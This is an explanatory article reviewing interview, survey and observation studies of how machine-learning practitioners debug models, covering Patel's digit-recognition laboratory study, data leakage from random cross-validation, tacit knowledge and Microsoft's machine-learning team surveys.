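# How machine-learning practitioners debug models and run experiments: what interview and observation studies found

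## How researchers study the work of building models

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. The resulting model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of what it shows. Practitioners are the engineers, data scientists and researchers who build, train, test or maintain models. They spend much of their time on experiments because nobody can tell from the code alone how a model will behave.

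Papers and code record the experiments that worked, but seldom why somebody tried them, which results looked suspicious, or how many weeks went into finding a fault. Since 2008, researchers in human-computer interaction and software engineering have tried to recover this information by interviewing practitioners, surveying them and watching them work. Their studies describe practice at the time, and some of it has changed a good deal since.

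### Training and testing a model

In *Lowering the Barrier to Applying Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how programmers train models, Patel (2012) explains the work through an imaginary programmer, Ada, who wants a computer to read handwritten postcodes on American mail. She scans thousands of envelopes and splits the postcodes into tens of thousands of pictures of single digits. She pays people to label each picture with the digit it shows. Then she writes code to compute features, which are numbers that help tell one digit from another, such as the share of the ink in the upper half of the picture. In 2012, programmers ordinarily designed features by hand. Neural networks now mostly learn them from the raw pixels, but the rest of the procedure is much the same.

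Ada divides her pictures into two sets that do not overlap. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The other set, called held-out data, is not used in training. If the model gets 850 of 1,000 held-out digits right, its accuracy is 85%. Ada would learn much less from its score on the training pictures, since a model can do well on those by memorising them.

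The score from a single split depends partly on luck, so practitioners often use cross-validation. They divide the data into *n* parts, train a model on *n* − 1 of them, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. With 1,000 pictures and *n* = 10, Ada trains ten models on 900 pictures each and averages the ten scores.

Her first models do badly. She creates new features, checks whether her pictures are representative of real handwriting, collects more of them, and looks for mistakes in her code. She may also change the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model. She retrains and tests the model after every change. When she connects it to the sorting system, she finds that real handwriting is too varied for any model to read perfectly. She has the model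 output a confidence score for each digit and sends the low-scoring digits to a person.

### Failures without an error message

When an ordinary program goes wrong, programmers can usually compare it with a specification, and the fault is in the code. Patel points out that a programmer who trains a model has less to guide them, because the model's behaviour comes from both code and data, and a poor score may only mean that the data are not good enough for the task. Someone debugging a model, that is, trying to find out why a trained model behaves badly, therefore starts out unsure where to look.

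The screen often shows nothing that helps find a bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which stop or hang a program, from silent bugs, which make it behave wrongly without raising an error. Ada's digit reader could fail silently in at least four places.

If the code shuffles the pictures and the labels separately, almost every picture gets another picture's label. Training still runs to the end and saves a model, but its guesses are right only about as often as random ones.

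A model can fail because of its data even when the code is correct. One researcher told Patel about a model that did well in cross-validation and then failed in use. Months of testing revealed that a single person had supplied most of the training data. Random splitting had put that person's examples in both the training and test sets every time, so the score measured how well the model worked for that person. More varied data improved the results significantly.

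A wrong setting can make a problem look hard. If Ada's learning rate is too low, her model barely improves in the time she gives it, and she may blame her features. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed engineers who run models in live products and heard of a subtler mistake. People forget to give parallel data-loading processes different random seeds (the starting values for random choices), and the model then performs worse than they expected.

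The test may also be wrong when the model is fine. Suppose Ada's program stores 100 predictions in a column and 100 labels in a row, then checks whether they match. Common numerical libraries will compare every prediction with every label, making 10,000 comparisons instead of 100. If each of the ten digits appears equally often, even a perfect model's predictions will match in only a tenth of these comparisons, because 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10. The program will report 10% accuracy, and Ada will try to fix a model that already works.

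Both the separate shuffling and the mismatched comparison come from real bug reports. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a checking tool for models built with the PyTorch library, sorted 28 reproduced cases from an earlier collection. Thirteen raised an error, six were really questions, and nine were silent errors. Six of the nine silent errors lay outside the model, where a tool that examines only the model cannot detect them. In a second collection, which contained only silent errors, 15 of 18 lay outside the model.

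Silent bugs also occur in specialist software. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 from the public issue pages of two NVIDIA libraries for training large models, and found three more in the latest stable releases, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. None of these counts shows how often silent bugs occur. A bug enters such a collection only after somebody has noticed it, and people are slowest to notice silent bugs.

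### Asking people and watching them

Practitioners have to suspect a problem before they can prove it, and researchers can study where that suspicion came from by asking them or watching them work. Lethbridge, Sim and Singer (2005), in *Studying Software Engineers*, describe the trade-offs between these approaches for software work in general. Asking covers the widest range of topics and is the only way to find out what people think or feel, but people do not remember past events very accurately. They suggest that recording developers as they edit and compile code is a far better way to learn which features of a programming language cause the most errors than collecting developers' opinions.

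The most common way to ask practitioners about their work is the semi-structured interview, in which the researcher prepares themes but can follow up on answers. Shankar and colleagues interviewed each engineer by video for 45 to 75 minutes on six themes, ranging from the kind of task to the handling of bugs in live systems. Patel had researchers choose a past project, describe it from conception to completion, and draw the process on a notepad as they talked. An hour-long interview can cover a year of work, including problems an observer would probably miss, such as the model that fit one person too closely, which took months to figure out. But interviews rely on people's own accounts, and people may leave out or change the dull or embarrassing parts.

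With a survey, researchers can put fixed questions to many more people and learn how widespread an opinion is among those who reply. The answers are still self-reported, and researchers cannot ask respondents to explain odd ones. Lethbridge and colleagues warn that a badly worded question produces replies that no one can interpret.

Researchers commonly analyze interview transcripts using thematic analysis, in which they label passages and group the labels into recurring themes. Shankar and colleagues used a closely related method, grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the transcripts. Two people labeled the interviews independently, met to discuss surprises, and revised the labels until they no longer needed changing. The team kept recruiting until new interviews stopped adding to the findings. This process guards against one person's idiosyncratic interpretations, but it can't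 recover what interviewees left out. Nor can researchers estimate how common a habit is among all engineers from the fact that ten of 18 interviewees mentioned it, especially if they found some of the 18 through their own professional networks.

These studies observe people in two main ways. In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they work. In contextual inquiry, the researcher watches someone do a realistic task and asks about it along the way. Either method can reveal things that people do not notice about themselves, such as an hour spent on one step while the fault was in another. In a laboratory study first published in 2008, Patel had students think aloud while building a digit reader much like Ada's. One program recorded their screens and another repeatedly saved copies of their files. From those copies, Patel could later rebuild most of the students' models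 as they had been at each stage and measure their accuracy, without relying on what the students said.

Observing people at work takes time. Patel's task lasted about four hours, and Patel chose handwriting because anyone can judge it by eye and produce more of it on the spot. A project that runs for months on data only a specialist understands will not fit into a session like that. People may also work differently because someone is watching them. Lethbridge and colleagues raise this risk, usually known as the Hawthorne effect, and recommend combining several methods so that researchers can check the results of each against the others.

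### How far people can report their own thinking

Asking people about their work is limited by their insight into their own thinking as well as by their memory. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot directly observe the mental processes behind their choices, and that when asked to explain a choice, they work out a plausible cause much as an outsider would. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

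An older experiment they retell is closer to debugging. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them credited that one.

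Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the questions were largely at fault. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. In many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked too late, or asked about things that had never been in participants' memory, such as why they behaved differently from strangers in another group. Reports given during a task are much more reliable. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

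The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. An interviewer can therefore be fairly confident in a practitioner's account of what was on the screen and what the next experiment was. Both papers give reason to distrust the answer to a question like "What made you suspect the data?" when it is asked six months later. Thinking aloud also has limits. Ericsson and Simon found that people stop reporting steps that practice has made automatic and tend to fall silent under heavy mental load, so a transcript is most likely to miss an expert's quickest judgments and the hardest minutes of a search.

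### Knowledge that is unwritten and knowledge that is inexpressible

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell," the classic statement of what philosophers and sociologists call tacit knowledge. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or simply have not, put into words, formulae or diagrams. This distinction matters greatly when planning an interview, because people may be able to explain what they simply have not yet put into words.

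Collins's case is the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once it is set vibrating. A Moscow group had reported extremely long times for about 20 years before anyone in the West could match them. A Glasgow group did so in 1999, after the two laboratories had exchanged visits. Some of what the Glasgow group learned was easy to explain. The Russian visitor made exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved a pumping time of two and a half hours, and hung the crystal on a very short thread. A drawing in the Russians' book showed the short thread, but readers could easily take the drawing for a schematic. Other things were hard to put into words. The thread needed a trace of grease, which the visitor supplied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A physicist explaining the right amount could only tell Collins that "there's a feel for what's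 enough."

Collins sorts such knowledge into five kinds, and they differ in how well an interview could reach them:

- Concealed knowledge is what people keep back, or what journals have no room for. A direct question may be enough, if the person is willing.
- Mismatched salience means that the expert does not realise a detail needs mentioning and the newcomer does not know to ask. Follow-up questions can find it, more easily if the interviewer has done similar work.
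- Ostensive knowledge has to be pointed at or felt, like the amount of grease. An interview can establish that it exists and little more.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without anyone knowing that it does. Only an observer has much chance of catching it.
- Uncognised knowledge resembles the ability to form sentences in one's native language, which people pick up by long imitation and cannot explain.

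Collins makes a simpler distinction in his later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He calls knowledge "relational" when people could describe it if someone took the trouble, and distinguishes it from bodily skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, and from knowledge that belongs to a community.

Much of the knowledge that guides machine-learning experiments may be relational, meaning that people could put it into words but have had no occasion to. The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described undocumented "tribal knowledge" about their systems, which builds up when people fix things faster than they document the fixes. Interviews can draw out this kind of knowledge. They may work less well for a practitioner who glances at a training curve and feels that it is wrong. If pressed for a reason, that person may well produce one, but Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers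 suggests that it could be unreliable.

Both cases count as unwritten judgment, meaning the choices and suspicions that guide experiments but don't appear in papers, code or documentation. The line between the two also shifts. Collins notes that as a field comes to understand its methods, people learn to state things they had been doing without realizing it.

The three designs described so far reach different parts of it.

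| Study | Year | Method | People | Kind of participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, interviews | 2008 (thesis 2012) | Interviews about one past project, 40 to 90 minutes | 11 | Computer science researchers who had trained models for use in applications |
| Patel, laboratory study | 2008 (thesis 2012) | Think-aloud on a set task, about four hours, with screen recording | 10 | Graduate students with some classroom experience of machine learning |
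| Shankar and colleagues | 2022 | Semi-structured interviews, 45 to 75 minutes | 18 | Engineers responsible for models in live products |

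## Ten programmers build a digit recogniser under observation (2008)

Both of Patel's studies are part of one project, first described in *Investigating Statistical Machine Learning As A Tool For Software Development* (Patel, Fogarty and colleagues, 2008). Patel's thesis gives most of the detail. The team wanted to know why people who can write ordinary software have trouble training a model. Patel interviewed 11 researchers, designed a laboratory task around the difficulties they described, and watched ten other people attempt it.

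### What the researchers remembered

Some of the 11 interviewees were machine-learning researchers looking for problems to try their algorithms on. The rest worked in human-computer interaction and had a problem they hoped machine learning would solve. Patel explained in a 2010 summary that this mix should reveal the usual difficulties and the best ways around them. The projects ranged from recognising facial expressions to modelling musical style. Every interviewee had published several papers at leading venues, so Patel probably heard mostly about projects that eventually succeeded.

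When they sketched their work, they drew much the same steps that Ada followed, but in practice they kept returning to earlier ones. One researcher, with help from machine-learning specialists, tried one algorithm after another in Weka, a widely used program with a large library of them, without success. The researcher then went back and designed new features, after which a simple algorithm gave good results. The specialists had been less help with designing features, which depends more on knowledge of the data than of algorithms.

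For several months, another researcher trusted a model that sorted posts from an online forum. A colleague had computed the features, the scores were high, and the researcher never looked at the posts. The researcher eventually checked which features the model relied on and found one with hardly any plausible connection to the event it was supposed to detect. Spammers had happened to flood the forum during that event, and the model had learned to detect the spam. It did worse without the spam features. Testing on held-out posts did not reveal the problem, presumably because the training and test posts both contained the spam.

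Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason to be wary when people explain their own past choices. The spam story is better supported than most recollections, because the researcher removed the features and saw performance fall. It is less clear what finally made the researcher look.

The researcher whose model had overfitted to one person reported a similar problem. The system scored 85% to 90% in cross-validation but then "worked extremely well for some people and not well for others." Another interviewee had learned to plan for such differences by training several models and testing, at the start of each deployment, which one suited each person best.

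One machine-learning expert did much of the work before there was any score to look at, drawing simple plots of each candidate feature and looking for a signal. The expert generally didn't train anything until confident that the features would work. Patel attributes this to the expert knowing the algorithms well enough to predict what they would pick up. This kind of judgment probably goes unrecorded, because a paper on the finished model would have little reason to mention features that looked unpromising in a plot. But Patel relied on the expert's own account, and nobody measured how often the expert was right or how many useful features were discarded.

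A less experienced researcher also wanted to know why the system behaved as it did, but couldn't work through an algorithm mentally. This person stopped using learning algorithms and wrote rules by hand, accepting that a trained model might be more accurate. When the system made a mistake, they could at least step through the rules and find the one that caused it.

### The task

Patel recruited students with some classroom experience of machine learning, after finding early on that people without any made very little progress. All ten had programmed in Java, and four had used Weka. Each worked alone in a quiet office, thinking aloud, and could look up anything on the internet.

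Each participant wrote digits with a stylus on a tablet, which stored each one as a small picture. They wrote Java code to compute features from the pictures, loaded the results into Weka, and trained and tested a model there. They could also plug the model into a simple calculator that read handwriting. The calculator lagged noticeably if the features took too long to compute. They had four hours for this, with a break halfway through. The 2008 paper describes a five-hour study, presumably counting the tutorial and the break.

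After the break, Patel gave everyone 200 labelled digits written by four other people, and told them their final models would be judged on recognising other people's digits fast enough for interactive use. Everyone received a $50 gift certificate, and the person with the best model got another $50.

Patel planted no faulty records in the data because handwriting was already difficult enough. Researchers did plant them in a 2020 study of interpretability tools. Most tools at the time of Patel's study were built on the assumption that random cross-validation was a valid test, but Patel knew from the interviews that it could be badly misleading for data collected from people. Patel wanted, in part, to see whether any of the programmers would notice this problem and change the test.

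This assignment was much easier than a real project because Patel had already chosen the problem, assembled the tools and written the code that passed data between them. Unfamiliar data also cannot explain any mistakes the students made in testing.

### How all ten overestimated their models

Each of the four writers had written every digit five times, giving 50 digits per writer. All ten participants pooled the four writers' digits, often with some of their own, and ran ten-fold cross-validation with a random split. With only the four writers' 200 digits, a participant would train the model on 180 in each round and test it on the other 20.

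Suppose one of those 20 is a 4 by the first writer. The same writer wrote four other 4s, and each has about a 90% chance of being in the training set (180 of the remaining 199 places). The chance that the model has trained on none of them is roughly 1 in 16,000. People tend to write a given digit the same way each time, so the model can get this 4 right by matching it to the writer's other 4s, which won't help it with a stranger's handwriting. The participants were measuring how well their models recognised more digits from the same few people, although Patel had told them the models would have to recognise other people's.

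To test how well a model recognises digits from new writers, a participant has to hold out all of one writer's digits. They would train on the 150 digits from three writers, test on the fourth writer's 50, repeat this until each writer had been left out once, and average the four scores. Any digits of the participant's own would form a fifth group. It would have been simpler to train on their own digits and test on the 200 from the four writers. An average over four writers is only a rough estimate, but a result far below the random cross-validation score would have been a clear warning. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, lists that gap as the sign of "subject leakage", meaning that related records from one person occur in both the training and test data.

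Participant 10 started to do this, training on three writers and testing on the fourth, but went back to Weka's default, random cross-validation, because it was easier. The final test alone would not distinguish participant 10 from the other nine, but Patel was watching and could see that at least one of the ten had thought of a better test.

Afterwards, Patel tested every model on 2,000 new digits from 20 people, none of which the participants had seen.

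| Participant | Own estimate | Accuracy on new digits | Overestimate (points) | Training examples | Kept a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 84.7% | 3.1 | 688 | Yes |
| 2 | 98.0% | 75.3% | 22.7 | 200 | No |
| 3 | 89.1% | 78.3% | 10.8 | 258 | No |
| 4 | 95.6% | 82.9% | 12.7 | 250 | No |
| 5 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 6.6 | 425 | Yes |
| 6 | 90.4% | 78.0% | 12.4 | 230 | No |
| 7 | 72.0% | 56.9% | 15.1 | 200 | No |
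| 8 | 26.5% | 22.8% | 3.7 | 200 | No |
| 9 | 92.8% | 78.8% | 14.0 | 320 | Yes |
| 10 | 93.4% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 500 | Yes |
| Mean | 83.7% | 72.7% | 11.0 | 327 | |

Every participant's estimate was too high, by 11 percentage points on average. A difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance (Patel's paired t-test, *t*(9) = 5.96, *p* < .001).

Ranking the models by estimated accuracy also gave the wrong order. Participant 2 had the highest estimate, 98.0%, but came eighth on the new digits with 75.3%. Participant 1 had the third-lowest estimate and tied for first place. Participant 2 stopped with time remaining, expecting about two mistakes per hundred digits, but the model made about 25. An interviewer who asked participant 2 about the project a year later would probably have heard that the model was 98% accurate.

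Participant 2 had made a second mistake of the same kind. An algorithm had generated so many features that the model was too slow for the calculator, so participant 2 used another algorithm to choose the best ones. The second algorithm scored features by random cross-validation on the entire dataset, which favours features that work well for the people already in it. Patel thinks this probably made the overestimate worse.

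Splitting up the writers' digits may explain only part of the 11-point difference. When people try dozens of versions and keep the one with the best score, that score is usually somewhat lucky. The 20 new writers' handwriting may also have been harder to read. Patel did not report retesting the ten models with one writer held out at a time, which would have shown how much each cause contributed.

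### The same mistake among published researchers

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, isolated the effect by changing only how they split the data into training and test sets. They trained models to identify activities from smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, walking, lying down, and going up and down stairs. With data from two people and a random split, the models appeared to be wrong 2% of the time. When they trained on one person and tested on the other, the error was 27%. With all 30 people, and more of them in each training set, the error on new people fell to about 7%, while the random split still gave about 2%.

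They explain the cause with an invented example. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. If the recordings are split randomly into training and test sets, the model only has to learn that 0.4 belongs to a healthy person and 0.6 to an ill one. It then scores 100% by identifying the four people, while learning almost nothing about the disease. If each person is held out in turn, the model gets the slow healthy person and the fast ill person wrong and scores about 50%, no better than guessing.

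Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Almost half had split their data at random, in the same way as the students in Patel's laboratory.

More data may help, but it matters whose data it is. Patel found that participants with more training examples overestimated less (*F*(1, 7) = 14.00, *p* < .01), after leaving out participant 8, whose model barely worked. The number of examples accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the gap. Patel took this as a sign that large datasets reduce the problem. In the simulations by Saeb and colleagues, however, the gap narrowed as the number of people grew. Patel's participants worked alone, so most of their extra digits were presumably in their own handwriting and did not add more people to the data. Something else about the participants who collected more data may explain part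 of the pattern.

The error has persisted since 2008, though the tools have changed. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series such as heart traces. In 24 of them, the split between training and test data was wrong for the task. For example, one dataset is used to train models to recognise hand movements from muscle signals, and recordings of all five people appear in both the training and test data. For 65 datasets, they lacked the information to check the split.

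They applied two different rules because the right split depends on what the model is for. A model that recognises movements in strangers needs test data from new people, but a model that identifies a known person needs new recordings of that person, because holding the person out of the training data would make the test impossible. A program can't choose the split from the data alone, so whoever sets up the test has to consider how people will use the model. Patel's participants had this information but didn't use it when they set up their tests.

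Language models can now help people remember to check for leakage between training and test data. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six of them a 2021 paper on recognising gestures from a drone. The paper used recordings of six people, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported about 99% accuracy. All six language models answered that the same people were probably in both sets. However, Varga's prompt had pointed them to the problem by asking whether the method was free of data leakage. Somebody in participant 2's position, with 98% on the screen and no reason to doubt it, might not think to ask that. Varga also didn't give the models a sound paper for comparison, so the study doesn't show how often they would raise a false alarm.

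### Going back, and seeing the data

Patel picked out participants 1 and 6 to compare how people spent their time. Participant 1 worked on features for a while and then kept moving between all the steps, drawing more digits, revising the features, trying other algorithms and testing the result. The model improved steadily and reached 84.7%. Participant 6 spent almost the whole of the first two hours on features and had one of the least accurate models at the break. (The thesis says in one place that participant 6 was stuck on choosing an algorithm, but the timeline and the rest of the account point to features.)

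After the break, participant 6's model got noticeably better with no significant change to its features or algorithm. It had been trained on too few examples, and participant 6 hadn't gone back to check. The comparison fits what the interviewees said about doubling back, but it covers only two people, one of whom ended up with three times as many training examples as the other. Participant 6's final 78.0% was also about average. This mistake is less common now that people design fewer features by hand, although they can still spend hours on the wrong step.

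The tools made it harder to know which step was wrong. Once participants had loaded their features into Weka, they could no longer see the picture behind each row of numbers. If the model misread a digit, they couldn't check in Weka whether the handwriting was odd, the label wrong or the feature badly computed. Participant 9 worked around part of the problem by starting with a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions that a person can read, to see which features were useful. Participant 9 switched to a more accurate model, which was nearly impossible to interpret, only after finishing the features.

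Patel then built Gestalt, a programming environment that shows the original example next to its features and the model's answer. In a later study, participants looked for bugs in existing machine-learning programs, using either Gestalt or a baseline tool similar to the mathematical software Matlab. They found and fixed more bugs with Gestalt, and all of them preferred it. This was a test of Patel's own tool, but the result supports the idea that the students struggled partly because they couldn't see their data.

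### The four who kept logs

Participants 1, 5, 9 and 10 recorded which versions they had tried and how accurate each one was. Some wrote on paper, and others put the settings in the name of the saved model, as in "LogitBoostWith8To18EvenWindow-Iter=10.model". These four participants' final models averaged 83.2% accuracy on the new digits, compared with 65.7% for the other six. Without Participant 8, who scored 22.8%, the second average would still be only 74.3%.

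The four participants who kept a log did better on average than the other six, but the study can't show whether the logs helped. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result, since only one other choice of four people from the ten, out of 210 possible choices, would give an average as high. But the participants decided for themselves whether to keep a log, and the four who did also had the most training data. They used between 320 and 688 examples, while nobody else used more than 258. The logs may have helped, the extra digits may have helped, or more careful people may tend to do both. People whose models kept improving may also have had more results worth writing down. To find out, a researcher would have to decide at random who keeps a log, and would need many more than ten people.

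The interviews give a better reason for keeping records. When the researcher with the forum posts discovered the spam, months of earlier results became doubtful. The spam might have made worthless features look useful and good ideas look like failures. The only way to find out was to rerun the important experiments, which requires a record of exactly what each one involved.

The participants' logs would not have been enough to recreate their experiments. On one paper log that Patel reproduces, the participant wrote down algorithms and accuracies but not which dataset or features had produced them. A person can remember those details for four hours but probably not for several months, and Patel suggested following people for weeks or months to see whether they could recreate their early experiments. Later researchers asked engineers who run models in live products about their experiment records.

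## Microsoft studies its own machine-learning teams (2016 to 2019)

Patel watched people work alone on a task that lasted an afternoon. In a company, teams build models together and keep them running for years, often on data that somebody else collected. Microsoft was a convenient place to study this because it had many such teams and employed researchers who could question them. Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2016), in *The Emerging Role of Data Scientists on Software Development Teams*, report that by 2015 over 600 Microsoft employees belonged to a new "data and applied science" profession, and more than 1,600 others had joined mailing lists on the subject.

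### Fourteen interviews and 551 questionnaires

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), the best-known of these studies, began with 14 semi-structured interviews. The researchers started with the leaders of teams that had long used machine learning, such as the Bing search team, then asked interviewees to suggest others (snowball sampling). Nine of the 14 were managers. Managers can compare many projects, but some may not have debugged a model themselves for years.

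The researchers turned the topics from the interviews into a questionnaire, sent it to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and received 551 replies, or about 13%. (The paper gives 13.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Most respondents were data scientists or software engineers. Only 21% were managers, which helped balance the interviews. Respondents described how they divided their time, what they found difficult, which "dream tools" they wanted and what practices they would recommend. For each open question, two to four researchers sorted the answers into groups, which the whole team then reviewed.

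All of the data in Amershi and colleagues' study are self-reports, although they describe the work as "observing software teams". Respondents also chose to take part, so people with strong opinions or spare time may be overrepresented.

### The nine stages

The researchers organised their survey around a nine-stage workflow that Microsoft teams already used in various versions.

1. Model requirements: the team decides whether machine learning can do the job and what type of model to use.
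2. Data collection: it gathers photographs of streets. It may also start from a model that someone has already trained on a large general collection of images.
3. Data cleaning: it removes corrupted or inaccurate records.
4. Data labelling: people mark the pedestrians in each photograph.
5. Feature engineering: the team chooses what information to extract from the photographs. With neural networks, this mostly merges into the next stage.
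6. Model training: a learning algorithm fits the model to the labelled photographs.
7. Model evaluation: the team tests the model on held-out photographs and, for something as critical as this, probably has people examine the results too.
8. Model deployment: it installs the model in cars.
9. Model monitoring: it watches for errors on the road.

If the team took all its photographs in summer, the cars may start missing people in heavy coats in December. Engineers who notice this while monitoring the model have to go back and collect winter photographs, clean and label them, and train the model again. A team can return from evaluation or monitoring to any earlier stage, and from training to feature engineering. Patel's interviewees had also described returning to earlier stages. Ordinary software teams also revise their work, but Amershi and colleagues argue that machine learning takes an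 unusual amount of experimentation.

Debugging is not one of the nine stages, so an engineer who spent a week finding out why the model missed people in coats might have reported that week as evaluation, data cleaning or training. The survey also asked about time spent on "cross-cutting activities", but the paper doesn't report how much of that time went into looking for faults.

### Data, reuse and entanglement

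Amershi and colleagues argue that machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software in three ways: data are harder to manage than code, reusing a model takes special skills, and models are harder to keep separate. They based this view on respondents' answers and on discussions with Microsoft's own experts, so it is partly the researchers' judgment and not a count of the answers.

Programmers have very good tools for tracking versions of their code, but in 2019 they had nothing comparable for data. The structure of a dataset could change many times a day. To record something new about how people used a product, engineers had to wait for updated software to reach those people and start sending data. Some teams tagged each model with its version and the data used to train it, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that had extracted it. Such tags would have supplied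 the dataset information missing from the paper log that Patel reproduced.

Trained models are harder to reuse than code because they consist largely of numbers that a learning algorithm has set. A programmer can copy a software library and edit its code, but can't usefully edit a model's numbers by hand. To use the model on a different kind of input, engineers may have to retrain or replace it, which takes new data and knowledge of machine learning. This difference has shrunk since 2019, because developers can adapt language models to many tasks by writing a prompt, meaning instructions in ordinary language. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied Microsoft teams that were adding these models to products.

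Models are "entangled" when changing one affects how well the others work, even if separate teams wrote the code. Engineers may have tuned a later model to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, for instance, so that correcting those mistakes makes the whole system worse. Amershi and colleagues cite Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who investigated a system that writes captions for photographs. (Nushi and Kamar also worked on the 2019 paper.)

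The system runs three models for each picture. A detector produces a list of words that probably apply to the picture, with a score for each. A language model, which doesn't receive the picture, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker selects the sentence that best fits the picture.

One photograph with no blender in it received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had included "blender", but with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model had then produced the implausible sentence, though *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) points out that it ranked only 108th among the model's 500 sentences. The reranker selected it anyway. Better output from any of the three models might have prevented the mistake, so it can't clearly be attributed to one of them.

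Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed "computer". When the researchers corrected the list, the caption got worse. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, and the new caption mentioned a person instead.

To find out which model most needed improvement, Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrections back into the system and had workers judge the resulting captions.

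| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities slightly reduced the number of good captions, both on its own and when the objects were also corrected. The differences were seven and 11 photographs out of 1,000, which could be chance. The comparison between models showed more clearly that the system's designers were wrong to assume that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. They knew the system as well as anyone, but needed an experiment to find out where its errors came from. The full set of corrections and judgments cost $1,850.

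This problem persists with language models. One manager told Nahar and colleagues that after changing a model or a prompt, "you have to go through everything again."

### Which problems people reported

Amershi and colleagues compared the difficulties that 308 respondents mentioned. They divided them into three roughly equal groups by years of experience with AI and ranked the difficulties within each group.

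| Difficulty | Rank, low experience | Rank, medium | Rank, high | Change in frequency, medium vs low | Change in frequency, high vs low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2% | +60% |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 | −69% | −78% |
| Hardware resources | 3 | 8 | 6 | −32% | +13% |
| End-to-end pipeline support | 4 | 2 | 4 | +65% | +41% |
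| Collaboration and working culture | 5 | 6 | 6 | +19% | +69% |
| Specification | 5 | 8 | 8 | +2% | +50% |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 | −49% | −62% |
| Guidance and mentoring | 5 | 21 | 18 | −83% | −81% |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 | +144% | +193% |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 | +154% | +210% |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 | +137% | +276% |

Data problems ranked first in every experience group, tied with education among the least experienced people. Education dropped to ninth among the most experienced, while tools rose from ninth to second and evaluation from 15th to fourth.

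The percentages are relative to the least experienced group. The +60% for data means that experienced people complained about data 1.6 times as often as that group, not that 60% of them complained about it. Likewise, if 3% of the least experienced people mentioned evaluation, an increase of 276% would mean that about 11% of experienced people did.

A large percentage can also come from very few answers. The paper doesn't give the counts, but all its percentages and ranks are consistent with as few as three mentions of evaluation in the low-experience group, seven in the medium group and ten in the high group. The matching counts for data would be 26, 25 and 37. If the real counts were close to these, the largest rise in the table would come from about seven extra answers, and the researchers could have changed the ranking by sorting a few answers differently.

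The pattern may partly reflect who does which job. Amershi and colleagues think it very likely that experienced people get the harder engineering tasks, and people who have never deployed a model have little reason to report problems with deployment. The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they gained experience. Those with many years of experience in 2019 had learned the work when the methods were different.

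The researchers tried to separate some of these influences with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the odds of mentioning a problem when the others are held constant. The factors were personal experience with AI, the team's experience with AI, total work experience, the number of current AI projects and formal education in the field. People with more personal AI experience were less likely to mention education as a problem (coefficient −0.18, *p* < .02). If the unit is a year, each extra year is associated with about 16% lower odds. Complaints about tools increased with the team's AI experience (coefficient 0.13, *p* < .001), but not significantly with the individual's. The paper lists five significant results, none of which concerns evaluation.

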